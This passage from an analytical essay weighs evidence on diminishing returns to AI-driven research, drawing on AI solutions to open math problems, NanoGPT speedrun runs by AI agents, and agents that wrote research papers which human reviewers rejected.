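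A count of solved problems is also a poor measure of a technology's level. The list has only 68 unsolved problems left, so progress on it has to slow eventually, even if progress in mathematics as a whole does not. And the count leaves out the problems that AI tried and failed to solve. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a figure that includes failed attempts, for a large release of results by OpenAI in October. The company's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, and 63% of those results were full solutions. Each result took about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber normally gets.

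β depends on how much computing the other 3,600 or so problems would take. Returns are diminishing slowly if most need twice as much, and fast if most need a thousand times as much. The number of problems with a full or partial result, 372, doesn't show which is the case.

Some mathematicians expect the supply of good problems to shrink. Thomas Bloom (not the economist Nicholas Bloom), who keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and expected a core of difficult problems to remain (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A commenter quoted by Willison (2026) compares AI-driven problem-solving to mining a non-renewable resource and warns that people may stop sharing promising research directions. But new theories also lead to new problems, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

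#### The same researcher on the same problem

A burst is easier to interpret if the researcher stays the same throughout. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 AI models tried to train NanoGPT to a fixed level in as few steps as possible. Each run had eight powerful graphics processors and lasted up to about eight days. Claude Fable 5 has the best result on the company's leaderboard, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The leaderboard's percentages imply that the models started from 3,290 steps. Fable 5 got down to 3,010 in the first day and to 2,726 after 8.7 days, so it saved about as many steps in the first day as in the remaining 7.7.

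Here an AI researcher faces clear diminishing returns, as Thorstad would predict. After the first day, total research time doubled about three times, but training efficiency rose by only 10%, which implies a returns parameter of about 0.05. The true figure is higher because the models also built on earlier human work, and if that work is counted, cumulative research doubled fewer than three times. But the figure is so low mainly because the task is narrow. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), on an earlier round, explains that the agents could change only the optimizer, which adjusts the model during training, and a few related settings. Improvements in such a small area run out quickly, even if the field has many other areas to explore.

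The leaderboard also shows the effect of a better researcher. Claude Opus 4.8 needed three days to reach 3,018 steps, while Fable 5 did slightly better in one day. Someone who compared the best results over time, without separating the models, would mistake part of this improvement for high returns to research effort.

Chen and colleagues' results have the same limitation. Their agents beat the best ideas of experienced human researchers after 6.4 hours on average, but the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best result so far normally rises more slowly as attempts accumulate. If attempts were random draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the best of nine would be 0.9 on average and the best of 99 would be 0.99. Eleven times as many attempts would close 90% of the remaining gap but raise the score by only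 10%, so whether returns look steep or mild again depends on the unit.

An experiment by Anthropic had a similar ceiling. Nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours on training a model without fully reliable labels, and closed 97% of the gap to a model trained with correct labels. That left little room for further progress on this measure, however good the agents' next ideas were.

#### Finding new problems

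For a whole field, returns depend partly on whether researchers find new directions when the old ones run out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested something close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, computing power for experiments and $3,000 to spend on running the AI model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

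The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was weak. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their work, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably have made no difference. For these agents on these questions, the return to extra effort was close to zero, for reasons unrelated to how hard the remaining discoveries were to make.

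The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is a tiny sample. But the problems were severe, and nearly all of them recurred in a second test with a different model and different software.

This is evidence about how much of AI research those models could do, not about β. The simple condition for an explosion assumes that AI does all the research. While people still have to choose the questions and recognise dead ends, more copies of the AI mostly speed up the other work. The tests used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat them with newer models on more papers. If newer models pass, research might speed up abruptly, but the first months of the speed-up would again provide little evidence about β.
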